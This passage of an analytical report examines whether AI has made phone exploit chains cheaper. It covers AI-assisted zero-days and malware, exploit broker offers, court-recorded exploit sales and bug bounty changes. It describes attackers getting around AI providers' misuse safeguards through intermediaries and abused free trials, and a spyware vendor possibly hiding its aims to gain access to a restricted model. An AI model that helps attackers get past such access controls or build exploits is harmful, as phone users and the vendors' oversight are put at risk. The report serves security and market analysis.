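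Memory tagging doesn't stop every memory error either. Google Project Zero writes that without Apple's extra check in the decoder, tagging would not have stopped the Dolby exploit on an iPhone, because the decoder manages its own memory. Pixel phones have included tagging hardware since the Pixel 8, but Google turns it on only for people who opt into Advanced Protection mode. An attacker who targets a Pixel without that mode on, or an older iPhone, doesn't have to bypass tagging.

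### An AI-developed zero-day in criminal hands

Memory tagging also does nothing against errors of logic. The first zero-day that Google believes criminals developed with AI exploited one of these.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check at login, in a popular web-based system administration tool. The script exploited an exception to the login check that the tool's developer had written into the code, and it required a valid username and password. The target was not a phone, and the attackers had no sandbox to escape.

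SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports what it calls the first confirmed case. Google itself says only that it has "high confidence" that the attackers used AI to help find and exploit the flaw. It bases this on the style of the code, which contained textbook formatting, long explanations and an invented severity score. Google does not believe the attackers used its own model, Gemini.

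Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the criminals' planned mass attack. SiliconANGLE adds that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with its use. The case is good evidence that criminals can get a real zero-day with AI's help, but it is weak evidence on whether they could build a phone chain.

Google thinks the leading models are particularly good at finding this type of logic flaw. When Maar's Android chains needed a separate sandbox escape, they used logic flaws in the phone makers' own software. So AI may help attackers find more of these escapes, which memory defences can't block. But Maar's chains still needed a memory error to take over the kernel.

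### Making an exploit work on many phones

NSO's head of research testified that the company broke into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020 (The Times of Israel, *Israel’s NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million*). At that scale, an exploit has to work almost every time, because a failed attempt can crash an app and leave evidence.

A chain is less reliable than its individual stages. If three stages each work 90 percent of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of the time. If each works 99 percent of the time, the chain works about 97 percent of the time. The 72.4 percent in Anthropic's Firefox test measures how often the model managed to write an exploit, not how often a finished exploit worked.

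Maar explains that exploits are hard to make reliable on Android because phones run different versions of the kernel and manufacturers modify it. Even two phones from the same company with the same kernel version can have different amounts of memory or numbers of processor cores, which can make an exploit fail. An exploit that covers them all may need a growing number of special cases.

Maar avoided much of this work by looking for bugs in software that each manufacturer ships across much of its range. The Samsung chain, developed on a Galaxy S23, also worked on two S26 models with different chips. But this approach required a separate chain for each group of manufacturers.

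Language models should be able to help with the repetitive work of running an exploit on each version, seeing where it fails and adjusting it. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen state-linked hackers experimenting with AI agents and deliberately vulnerable test systems, which suggests that they want to make exploits more reliable before using them. Calif's quick move from Android to iOS also suggests that AI can help with this work. But Calif demonstrated the WeChat attack on only one model of iPhone and one model of Pixel, so the attack's reliability on the many other phones that run WeChat is unknown.

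### Avoiding detection

Demonstrations seldom have to be stealthy. The WeChat attack makes the victim's phone ring, for example, which a spyware customer would want to avoid.

Attackers have used AI to disguise malware, with mixed results. Google Threat Intelligence Group found AI-written decoy code in two programs that Russia-linked hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. The decoy code does nothing important and is meant to make the malware look harmless, but in both programs it gave analysts a clue. One program checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. The other contained comments, apparently written by the model, that pointed out which parts of the code were unused.

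PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, uses AI once it is on a phone. It sends a description of the screen to Gemini, which replies with where to tap or swipe. This lets the program handle screens its developers did not plan for, but it has to keep contacting an outside AI service. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. PROMPTSPY is evidence that AI can make phone malware more adaptable, but not that AI can make it as stealthy as Pegasus.

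### Keeping a chain working

Maintaining an exploit chain can mean adapting exploits or replacing them, and Project Zero had to do both to target the Pixel 10. Each of Maar's two-stage chains needs at least two bugs, and patching any one of them breaks the chain.

AI has done well at adapting existing exploits. The Safari exploit that Claude adapted to a Mac came from Coruna, a kit that Calif's *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)* describes as a complete, professional chain for iOS 17, so the model could start from finished code. In April, Calif also published an "autonomous" analysis of an Apple kernel bug that was already public.

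Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean state hacking group APT45 send thousands of repetitive AI prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

Replacing a patched zero-day on a current phone is harder. AI should reduce the cost of replacing it by roughly as much as it reduces the cost of originally building that stage of the exploit chain. The public examples are individual repairs, so they can't show how much expert time a vendor would save over a year of updates.

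### Access to the strongest models

Exploit sellers may not be able to use the models that perform best in tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, and a spyware vendor might have to hide what it does to be approved.

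These restrictions will not completely stop exploit sellers from using AI. XBOW built its Chrome chain with a publicly available OpenAI model. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers get anonymous access to premium models through intermediaries and abuse free trials to reduce the cost. But a seller that relies on such access can lose it at any time and may have to show an outside company the bugs it is trying to keep secret.

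## What brokers offer and what buyers have paid

If AI makes phone exploit chains cheaper to build, governments may eventually pay less for them. Detecting that drop requires knowing what buyers paid before it, but most public figures are offers that brokers advertise to attract sellers. Recorded payments are far smaller than the largest offers, and most were not for zero-click chains.

### Advertised offers since 2015

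In September 2015 a new broker, Zerodium, promised $1 million to anyone who could take control of the latest iPhones and iPads remotely. Fortune (2015) called it the largest prize on record for such an exploit. Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, joined the market in 2018 with offers of up to $3 million. In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered $20 million for Android and iOS exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*.

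| Date | Broker | iPhone chain | Android chain | Highest offer in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium (temporary prize) | $1 million | None | $1.3 million |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | $0.7 million |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | Not known | $2.0 million |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million | $3.7 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Up to $2 million | Up to $2.5 million | $3.1 million |
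| September 2023 | Operation Zero | Up to $20 million | Up to $20 million | $20.6 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | Up to $5 million | $7 million |
| August 2025 | A new startup | $20 million for "any smartphone" | Same offer | About $19 million |

The last column uses annual averages of the US consumer price index. The figures for November 2015, 2016 and 2025 come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices that AI agents helped assemble. It is useful but contains mistakes, including the wrong date for the US sanctions on Operation Zero, so court papers and brokers' own announcements are better evidence where they exist.

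Inflation explains little of the rise. Crowdfense's top iPhone offer went from $3 million in 2018 to $7 million in 2024, a 2.3-fold increase, or 1.9-fold after inflation. Comparing Zerodium's 2019 offer of $2 million with Crowdfense's $7 million gives a larger increase, 3.5-fold, partly because Crowdfense was already offering more than Zerodium in 2019.

The product has changed too. The 2015 prize was for a remote takeover, and Fortune's description doesn't rule out a click by the victim. By 2019 Zerodium's top offers required a zero-click chain with persistence. Paganini (2019), in *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive*, reports that Zerodium offered $1.5 million for a zero-click chain through iMessage or WhatsApp without persistence. Crowdfense's current entry, as published by the security company TrendAI in 2026, doesn't mention persistence. If Crowdfense doesn't require persistence,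 the closest Zerodium offer is the $1.5 million one, and the rise since 2019 is steeper than the table suggests.

A headline about "a Telegram exploit" could refer to exploits with very different prices. In March 2025 Operation Zero offered up to $500,000 for a one-click exploit against the messaging app, $1.5 million for a zero-click one and $4 million for a full chain.

CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo by the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, confused one-click and zero-click prices. It stated that the price of a zero-click iPhone chain had fallen by $500,000, to $2 million. Zerodium had announced that it was paying less for one-click iPhone chains and more for zero-click exploits against iMessage and WhatsApp. Its $2 million offer for a zero-click iPhone chain had not changed since January.

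### Which offers were still open in 2026

Crowdfense's price list was still online in April 2026. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* records $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain and $5 million for an Android one, unchanged from 2024. ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, published that spring, gives the same maximums.

Crowdfense's 2024 list reportedly included an offer of up to $9 million for a zero-click chain delivered by text message, but TrendAI gives $7 million as the maximum for phones. Crowdfense may have dropped the higher offer, or TrendAI may have left it out.

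Zerodium's prices are now only of historical interest. Its last known public prices date from 2019, according to TrendAI. ForkLog says they stopped looking attractive once richer competitors arrived, and that faster updates by Apple and Google shortened the life of exploits and made the business riskier for brokers.

The United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates on 24 February 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that these were the first sanctions under a US law against the theft of American trade secrets. They bar Americans from doing business with the broker, and foreigners who help it risk being sanctioned too. This makes Operation Zero's $20 million offer worth less to researchers who may not be able to spend the money safely.

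New buyers keep appearing, but some of their offers deserve little trust. IRIS C2, which says it is based in Virginia, advertises million-dollar payouts and has gained more than 4,000 followers on X since January 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) found that its operators are two convicted felons whose recent ventures included fake intelligence companies.

None of this shows how brokers responded to the AI models of 2026. TrendAI looked at Crowdfense's list on 4 April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and months before XBOW and Calif published their most impressive AI-assisted exploits. An unchanged list would be weak evidence even at the end of the year, because brokers rarely revise their lists. Crowdfense's public maximum was still $3 million in September 2023, more than five years after its launch. Zelenyuk told TechCrunch at the time that Crowdfense and Zerodium were probably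 paying more and hadn't updated their lists. As a competitor, Zelenyuk had no obvious reason to overstate their offers.

### What Operation Zero paid Peter Williams

Court records give a rare view of what a broker actually paid. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant and became its general manager in October 2024. Trenchant is a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris and sells exploits to the United States and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole at least eight "cyber-exploit components" and, using the name John Taylor, sold them to Operation Zero. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

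That comes to about $162,000 received and $500,000 promised for each component, but the individual contracts varied widely. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the terms of three:

| Contract | Agreed price | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| First item, April 2022 | About $240,000 | Extra payments once the exploit proved to work, and for updates |
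| Second item, December 2023 | $2 million | Price "consistent with" a public offer |
| Eighth item, June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 at first, then two payments of $100,000 |

If the eight contracts came to $4 million, the other five items averaged about $250,000 each. The second item made up half the total.

The $1.3 million is also less than the full price of the eight items, because it covers only what Williams had collected when the FBI confronted him in August 2025. The last payment for the eighth item was due in September, and other payments depended on his keeping exploits working. Under one contract he was to receive $10,000 a month for at least three months of support.

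*Confirmed Historical Prices* divides Operation Zero's $20 million offer by the $162,000 average to conclude that the broker advertised 124 times what it paid. That ratio compares the maximum offer for a complete phone chain with the average first payment for parts of unknown products. Prosecutors never disclosed which products the eight items attacked. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* explains that Trenchant sold both finished tools and individual components, and the court papers identify the stolen goods only as Items 1 to 8.

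The $2 million contract is more informative. Court papers describe its price as consistent with an offer that Operation Zero had advertised that September, so the broker signed at least one contract in line with its public prices. But the match may not mean much, because SecurityWeek described the September announcement as an increase from $200,000 to $20 million, while Zetter Zero Day described it as a range between those amounts. If it was a range, almost any large contract would have fit.

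Even if the items did include phone exploits, Williams might have accepted less than an honest developer would, because he had not paid to develop them and anything he received was profit. He also couldn't show buyers his credentials without revealing the theft, and he could hardly approach Western governments with their own supplier's tools. His lawyer said he had picked the products he thought "least likely to create harm", and those products may also have been less valuable.

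Williams also could not offer true exclusivity, because Trenchant still had every exploit he sold and its customers could be using them. A South Korean broker later had code that Williams had written and sold to Operation Zero.

The exploits were worth much more to Trenchant. Williams told the FBI that two of them, Items 1 and 3, were worth about $35 million, although Operation Zero had agreed to pay only about $240,000 plus extras for Item 1. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that in May 2026 the court ordered Williams to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. The $35 million and $10 million figures are estimates of the harm to Trenchant, not market prices. Trenchant could sell the same exploit to several governments and charge for its upkeep, while Williams sold to one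 buyer at a time.

### Other recorded sales

Other public records describe goods that differ from a modern zero-click chain in identifiable ways. All the prices below come from *Confirmed Historical Prices*, which takes the Hacking Team deals from Tsyrklevich's analysis of the leaked emails.

| Year | Product | Buyer | Price | Main difference from a zero-click chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | iPhone exploit | US government contractor | $250,000 | Attacked a much less protected phone |
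| 2014 | Windows exploit for gaining full privileges | Hacking Team | $95,000 | One stage, on a computer |
| 2014 | Adobe Reader and kernel exploits | Hacking Team | About $200,000 | Two stages, on a computer |
| 2014–15 | Adobe Reader exploit, exclusive | Hacking Team | $80,500 | One stage, on a computer |
| 2016 | Exploit chain to unlock an iPhone 5C | FBI | $900,000 | Needed the phone in hand |

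The FBI's purchase is the closest to a phone chain. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, the bureau paid Azimuth Security, one of the two companies that later became Trenchant, for a chain that bypassed the passcode on an attacker's iPhone. The price was about $1.2 million in 2024 dollars.

Six months earlier, Zerodium had offered $1 million for a remote attack on newer iPhones, which should be worth more than a way to unlock a phone already in the FBI's possession. The FBI paid almost as much, probably because it urgently needed to open one particular phone and had few suppliers to choose from. A more patient buyer might have paid less for the same work.

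Buyers' offers for the same exploit can differ so much that a single bid may be a poor guide to its value. When Charlie Miller, the researcher who wrote about the trade in 2007, offered a Linux exploit to US agencies, one bid $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux, then bought it for $50,000 without that condition.

In the Hacking Team deals, the Windows exploit sold for 63 percent of the $150,000 its seller first asked, and the exclusive Reader exploit sold for about 80 percent of its $100,000 list price. Neither starting price was one that a broker had advertised to researchers, so we can't infer from these discounts what share of a Zerodium or Crowdfense offer a researcher would receive.

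The broker in the 2012 iPhone sale, who calls himself the Grugq, took a 15 percent commission, which left the developer $212,500. Shwartz charged 17 percent on sales to companies and 15 percent on sales to governments. These commissions are too small to explain why recorded sales are so far below the top offers. When a broker buys exploits and resells them, its cut makes its customers' total payments larger than its listed offer, because the list states what the researcher gets. A broker that pays $7 million for a chain and wants to keep 15 percent of the resale price has to charge its customers about $8.2 million in total.

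### What the price of a spyware contract covers

Spyware contracts involve much larger sums, and some include zero-click attacks on phones. But the price also covers service and depends heavily on how many phones the customer wants to infect.

According to a leaked NSO Group price list from 2016, the company charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for ten iPhone or Android targets. A hundred additional targets cost $800,000.

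| Package | Total price | Average per target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 targets | $1.15 million | $115,000 |
| 110 targets | $1.95 million | About $17,700 |

The price per target falls by 85 percent, and NSO could use the same exploits on all 110 phones. In the month the list became public, Zerodium was offering $1.5 million for a single iPhone chain, more than NSO charged for its ten-target package. NSO could sell access for less than the cost of a chain because many governments shared the expense.

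The contracts also vary too much to show a typical price. Mexico's government said it had spent $61 million on Pegasus in 31 contracts, but its attorney general's office had agreed to pay $32 million in one contract. If that contract was among the 31, the others averaged less than $1 million. Saudi Arabia reportedly paid $55 million in 2017, but without the number of targets and the length of service, readers can't tell whether it paid a higher rate or bought more.

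Resellers can also raise the price. NSO sold Pegasus to an intermediary for $5.5 million, and the intermediary charged Ghana's telecommunications regulator $8 million, or 45 percent more. That markup is at least three times the 10 to 15 percent that the Atlantic Council's interviewees described. The intermediary may have provided services of its own, but the $8 million is an even poorer guide to the price of the exploits than the $5.5 million.

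Intellexa's prices also varied with the package. Besides its €8 million offer, another proposal from 2022 came to €13.6 million. Governments could ask for different features, countries and numbers of phones, so the 70 percent difference is not evidence that exploits became more expensive within the year.

Contracts occasionally list exploits separately. In early 2012 an Egyptian customer paid Hacking Team €58,000 for access to its "Exploit Portal", about 8 percent of the €737,500 Egypt had spent with the company by 2015. Hacking Team's own purchases also suggest that exploits accounted for a small part of what customers paid. Its government customers paid it an average of about $630,000 each over the years, enough to buy at least fourteen of Toropov's non-exclusive Flash exploits.

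Hacking Team relied on fairly cheap exploits for computers, so exploits should make up a larger share of costs for a vendor that attacks current iPhones without a click. NSO's research budget of $59 million in 2024 suggests that they do. But if exploits make up, say, 30 percent of a vendor's costs, halving their cost would reduce the total by only 15 percent. A government might not notice that reduction in a contract that also changes the number of targets.

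### Why sellers receive less than the advertised price

A broker offers its advertised maximum only for an exploit that meets all of its requirements. Zerodium's payments depended on whether the chain was complete, how reliable it was, which phones and software versions it worked on, and whether the attacked program kept running afterwards. Its stated payments ranged from $2,000 to $2 million per submission. Its 2015 contest rules allowed it to decline to make an offer "for any/no reason".

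Brokers also limit how much they will buy. Crowdfense's 2024 programme had a budget of $30 million, enough for four iPhone chains at the top price. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, and OpenAI's automated run exploited 948 flaws of this kind. Buying all of those exploits at that price would cost about $95 million, more than three times the programme's budget. The advertised price applies to the next good exploit Crowdfense needs, and a large increase in supply could leave most sellers with much less.

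High offers also serve as advertising. Fortune couldn't determine whether Zerodium's $1 million contest was genuine or a publicity stunt. Crowdfense attracted attention in an unusually secretive industry by announcing a $10 million fund, though it refused to tell Vice who its investors were. CyberScoop's *The zero-day industry tries ‘transparency’ in Dubai* described the company as "deliberately making noise". A broker that announces $20 million gets press coverage and emails from researchers whether or not it pays that much. Cyber Security News reported that Zelenyuk also said Operation Zero's offers might be temporary and depended heavily on what was available on the market.

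The largest offers usually require exclusivity. A July 2026 lawsuit shows how much sellers value it. Magnet Forensics, which sells tools that help police get into phones, accused a former contractor of helping a competitor publish a flaw in the chips of some older iPhones. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), Magnet told the court that publication had alerted Apple and reduced the flaw's value to customers. Chawake (2026) reports in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* that a judge ordered the exploit taken offline. Magnet has an interest in claiming a large loss. But Apple can't easily patch the flaw, so Magnet would have had less reason to sue if its customers cared only about whether the exploit worked.

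Staged payment can reduce the sum further, because the seller may not receive the later instalments if the exploit fails early. Williams was to get only 60 percent of the price of his last item at first.

These reductions add up. Suppose Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for an iPhone chain, but a researcher's chain supports only some models and earns 60 percent of the maximum, or $4.2 million. If the exploit has an average life of six months, the 50-25-25 payment schedule pays about 88 percent of that, or $3.7 million. The researcher receives a little over half the advertised price, even though the broker has honored its terms.

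The 60 percent is an assumption, but the result falls within the range in *Confirmed Historical Prices*, which puts actual payments at 30 to 70 percent of advertised maximums. The compilation attributes this range to a 2022 academic study of brokers by Dellago, Simpson and Woods. It does not pair an offer with a payment for the same phone chain, so the range is at best a rough guide.

### An iPhone chain for $17,000

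On 27 April 2026 the security company Positive Technologies recorded a listing on a criminal forum that seems to contradict all these prices. In the company's *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026), an anonymous seller offers a complete chain for iOS 26.4.1 for $17,000, or $900 to $3,000 without exclusivity. The seller claims that the chain works 95 percent of the time on clean installations and can extract messages, photos and saved passwords.

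If this were a real sale of a working chain, it would mean that prices had collapsed. Crowdfense was offering $2.5 million to $3.5 million that month for a one-click chain through Safari, about 150 to 200 times the $17,000 price. A buyer could have resold the chain to a broker at a large profit. The seller could also have earned far more from Apple's bounty programme.

The description raises further doubts. The chain starts with flaws in WebKit, but the seller lists the entry point as "iMessage/Safari", so it is unclear whether the victim has to open a link. The seller also claims support for phones with Apple's A19 chip and mentions getting past two older defences, but doesn't mention Memory Integrity Enforcement, which those phones also have.

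The seller may have no exploit, or may be passing off old code as new. Leaked kits contain plenty of old code. According to ForkLog, Coruna contained 23 exploits for iOS versions up to 17.2.1, which would fail on an updated phone but might convince a careless buyer. The seller may also have a real exploit but no way to reach a broker that would trust an anonymous stranger. Even then, the $17,000 price would reflect a large discount for the risk of fraud, because the exploit is unverified and the seller is unknown.

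A figure counts as a price only if someone paid it and we know what they bought. The $50 million valuation of Calif's iPhone chain also fails this test because Calif refuses to sell it, although the company has a strong record. That valuation and the $17,000 listing are both from 2026 and differ by a factor of almost 3,000, so they could support very different conclusions about how AI has affected the market. The listing would become valuable evidence if investigators found the exploit on an updated phone and traced it to someone who had paid $17,000 for it.

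## What bug bounty payouts show

We know more about bug bounties than about broker deals because Apple and Google publish their bounty rules and some of their payouts. Since October 2025, both companies have raised their top rewards for phone exploit chains and cut rewards for common bugs. The cuts are good evidence that AI has made common bugs plentiful, but the increases are much weaker evidence about chains because there is no public record of anyone collecting either company's top zero-click reward.

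### How Apple and Google changed their rewards

Apple did not mention AI when it announced its higher rewards in October 2025. It wrote that its new defences had made iPhone exploits slower and harder to develop, and that it wanted to encourage research on the kinds of attack spyware vendors use. Two months later Csaba Fitzl, a Mac security researcher at Iru, noticed that Apple had cut several Mac rewards, and 9to5Mac confirmed it. The largest cut in dollars was to the reward for getting past all of the Mac's privacy controls, which make an app ask before it uses the camera or reads private files.

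Google cited AI when it changed its bug bounty rewards in spring 2026. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*, it said it was prioritising categories that "remain more challenging for automated AI tooling to find". Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, reported that Google reversed part of its cuts to Chrome rewards in October.

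| Maximum reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: zero-click chain | $1 million | $2 million |
| Apple: one-click chain | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Apple: attack that starts inside an app | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Apple: full bypass of the Mac's privacy controls | $30,500 | $5,000 |
| Apple: Mac sandbox escape | About $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Google: zero-click attack on a Pixel's security chip, with persistence | $1 million | $1.5 million |
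| Google: the same attack without persistence | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Google: full Chrome chain | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Google: basic report of a Chrome memory error | $7,000–$25,000 | $500 in spring, $2,000 since October |

The cut for better reports is smaller than the last row suggests, because Google pays a multiple of the base reward for bugs that are easier to reach or exploit. Some Chrome rewards fell to a tenth of their old level, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Those rewards are still low after October's increases. In early 2025, Google offered up to $50,000 for showing that an attacker could control what gets written to memory in the sandboxed process that displays web pages (*Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*). The new maximum is $8,000 (Gangwar 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*).

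The payout gap between chains and bugs has therefore widened. A full Chrome chain used to earn about 36 times as much as a basic bug in that sandboxed process. The ratio rose to 500 in the spring and has been 125 since October.

Google has narrowed its Android bounties to focus on Linux kernel flaws in components it maintains. For a flaw elsewhere in the kernel, researchers must prove that it is exploitable on an Android device. Without that proof, most of the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI's automated run exploited would probably earn nothing.

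Google's 2026 increase in its top reward is smaller than it looks. *Expanding the Android Security Rewards Program* (2019) introduced the $1 million prize and a 50 percent bonus for exploits found in preview versions of Android, so Google was already advertising a reward of up to $1.5 million that year. The original $1 million is worth about $1.2 million in 2024 dollars, so nearly half of the 2026 increase only makes up for inflation.

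The prize also requires a researcher to take over the Titan M, a separate chip that protects a Pixel's most sensitive data, while spyware usually needs only the kernel. In early 2025 Google offered at most $250,000 for an exploit chain that reached the kernel, a twentieth of what Crowdfense was advertising for an Android chain. Google Project Zero's Pixel 9 chain would have belonged in this lower-paying category if Google allowed its own employees to claim rewards.

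Apple offers $2 million for chains that do what spyware does on the latest iPhones. These are closer to what a broker's customer wants than the chains that earn Apple's widely quoted maximum of more than $5 million. Apple adds up to 100 percent for getting past Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off features attackers often exploit, and 50 percent for flaws that are new in a test version of its software. Together, the bonuses can raise the reward to $5 million. But a spyware vendor would have little use for a chain that depends on a flaw found only in test software, because it would not work on most people's phones. Without the test-software bonus, the maximum is $4 million.

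### What researchers have collected

From 2020 to October 2025, Apple paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers, or about $44,000 each. This total is less than NSO Group spent on research and development in 2024 alone. Apple mentioned several payments of $500,000 but none larger, although its top zero-click reward was then $1 million. Probably nobody had earned that reward, since Apple was trying to attract researchers and would likely have mentioned it.

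In February 2022, Google said its $1.5 million prize "remains unclaimed" (Google, 2022). Later that year it paid $605,000 for an Android chain, the highest reward in its programmes' history (Google, 2023). The Record's *Google bug bounty program paid a record $12 million last year* adds that the chain used five bugs and came from a researcher known as gzobqq. Neither source describes the chain as zero-click. The payment was three times the record set in 2019, when Google paid $201,337 for a one-click Pixel 3 chain. The largest payment in 2023 was $113,337, according to ITPro's *Google spent $10 million on bug bounty payouts last year*.

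A reward can go unclaimed even when someone is able to build the chain. NSO and its competitors have built zero-click chains, and they earn more by renting access to governments than they would from a one-time payment from Apple. An independent researcher's chain might also fail to meet one of the reward's conditions. For the full $1 million, Google required an exploit that worked on every vulnerable device and software version, survived a restart, and was barely visible to the user.

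TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million* reports that Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, over 40 percent more than in 2024, and expected to pay even more in 2026 despite the lower individual rewards. If that forecast is right, Google will be buying many more bugs at lower prices, as we would expect when bugs become easier to find. But the total covers all of Google's products, so it doesn't show how payments for phone bugs changed. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that one event for cloud software accounted for $1.6 million, almost a tenth of the year's payments.

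The clearest case of AI helping someone win a top reward is XBOW's Chrome chain. Cubbins (2026), in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*, calls the payment a record, but it was less than half of what gzobqq received in 2022.

Contests also pay for phone exploits. Exploits for Google's Pixel 10 earned $560,000 in total at Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). These results show that people can still break into a current phone for prizes well below broker offers. But prizes depend on the contest's rules, and an exploit only has to work at the contest to win.

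### More reports than the makers can check

AI has made bug reports easy to write, whether or not the bug is real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to find that more than 15 percent of the reports to their bounty programme described real vulnerabilities. By 2025 the share was below 5 percent, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*.

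That makes each real vulnerability more expensive to buy. If 15 percent of reports are valid, a maker has to check about seven to find one vulnerability, and at 5 percent, twenty. At the $50 to $500 per check used earlier, the cost of checking would rise from about $330–$3,300 per vulnerability to $1,000–$10,000, not counting the reward. A maker facing those costs might cut its rewards to discourage weak reports, even if real bugs were as hard to find as ever.

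Google has gone further and closed part of its open-source bounty programme. Since 1 October 2026, the programme has not accepted reports of vulnerabilities in Google's open-source products (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Google says the "vast majority" of the automated reports it received there were invalid, and it plans to give an update in early 2027. Its separate Android and Chrome programmes remain open.

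In June 2026, Apple instead capped the number of new reports a researcher can have open at once. A researcher who reaches the cap has to wait 30 days, but can ask for a higher limit at any time.

Apple still takes bug reports and pays for them, so accounts that call this a pause of its bounty programme are wrong. In August it paid $150,000 for a flaw in the servers that run its AI features (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). The pause mentioned in Apple's rules applies to individuals. If someone repeatedly sends invalid reports, such as untested AI findings, Apple may stop processing that person's reports for 180 days.

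Even during such a pause, Apple will consider a report that captures a "Target Flag", a marker in its operating systems that an exploit can reach only by gaining a certain level of control. Apple can check a captured flag automatically, and it pays for such reports before releasing a fix. Arin Waichulis of 9to5Mac thinks Apple introduced the flags, cut Mac rewards and set the cap to prepare for a flood of AI-written reports. The timing fits, but Apple gave that reason only for the cap.

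The cap has delayed real reports. Bynario, the small Italian company that Pesoli runs, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks. According to *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Apple's system accepted five of the company's reports this year and then refused more, including one on an exploit chain that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple has since contacted Bynario and begun reviewing its findings.

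### Why rewards for chains rose while others fell

One explanation is that the makers expect chains to stay hard for AI. Google said it raised rewards in categories it considers difficult for automated tools, which supports this. Common bugs no longer need a large reward because AI finds them anyway, including AI the makers run. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team uses language models to find and fix hundreds of security bugs. The two latest Chrome versions as of early August fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

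An outside report is worth less to a maker that would soon have found the bug itself. If fixing a bug prevents $20,000 of expected harm and Google has a 20 percent chance of finding it before an attacker does, a report is worth up to $16,000. That value falls to at most $2,000 if better tools raise Google's chance to 90 percent. Under its Chrome rules, Google is unlikely to pay for a bug that it would have fixed without the report.

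The other explanation is that a high top reward is cheap insurance for a phone maker. A zero-click chain can do far more damage in a spyware vendor's hands than a common bug can, and the maker pays only if someone reports one. If Apple expected to pay its top reward once in ten years, doubling it to $2 million would cost an extra $100,000 a year on average, compared with the $6 million to $7 million a year it already averaged in bounty payments. If so, Apple might raise the reward whether or not it expected AI to make chains easy to develop.

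Insurance seems the better explanation for Apple, which announced its increases before the strongest bug-finding models existed and gave spyware as the reason. Google's decision probably reflects both motives, but Google's judgement of what is hard for AI already looks dated for browsers. In the spring, it cut its rewards for simpler Chrome bugs but kept the reward for a full chain at $250,000. By August, XBOW had built a winning chain with a public model.

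The makers can also change their rewards easily. Google quadrupled its base reward for Chrome bugs less than six months after cutting it, and Apple warns researchers that past rewards don't guarantee future ones. If AI made zero-click chains common, Apple could pay for the first few and then lower the reward. Several top payments in quick succession, followed by a cut, would be much better evidence of cheaper chains than the current reward is.

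### One buyer sets the reward

Apple's bug bounty payouts are not market prices, because a researcher who wants an iPhone bug fixed can sell it only to Apple, the one company that can fix it. Apple sets the reward and decides whether a report qualifies. Unless the researcher has captured a Target Flag, Apple also decides how much to pay after it has fixed the bug, when the researcher has nothing left to withhold.

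Security researchers at Mysk reported a macOS bug to Apple in October 2025, and Apple fixed it in March 2026. Apple then told them that someone else had reported it first and paid them nothing, according to posts collected in *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026). Mysk doubted that two people would independently report such an old bug at about the same time, and said it would stop using Apple's bounty programme. Apple may well have been right, since AI makes such coincidences more likely. But researchers can't check whether someone else reported a bug first, which makes the expected reward lower than the published one.

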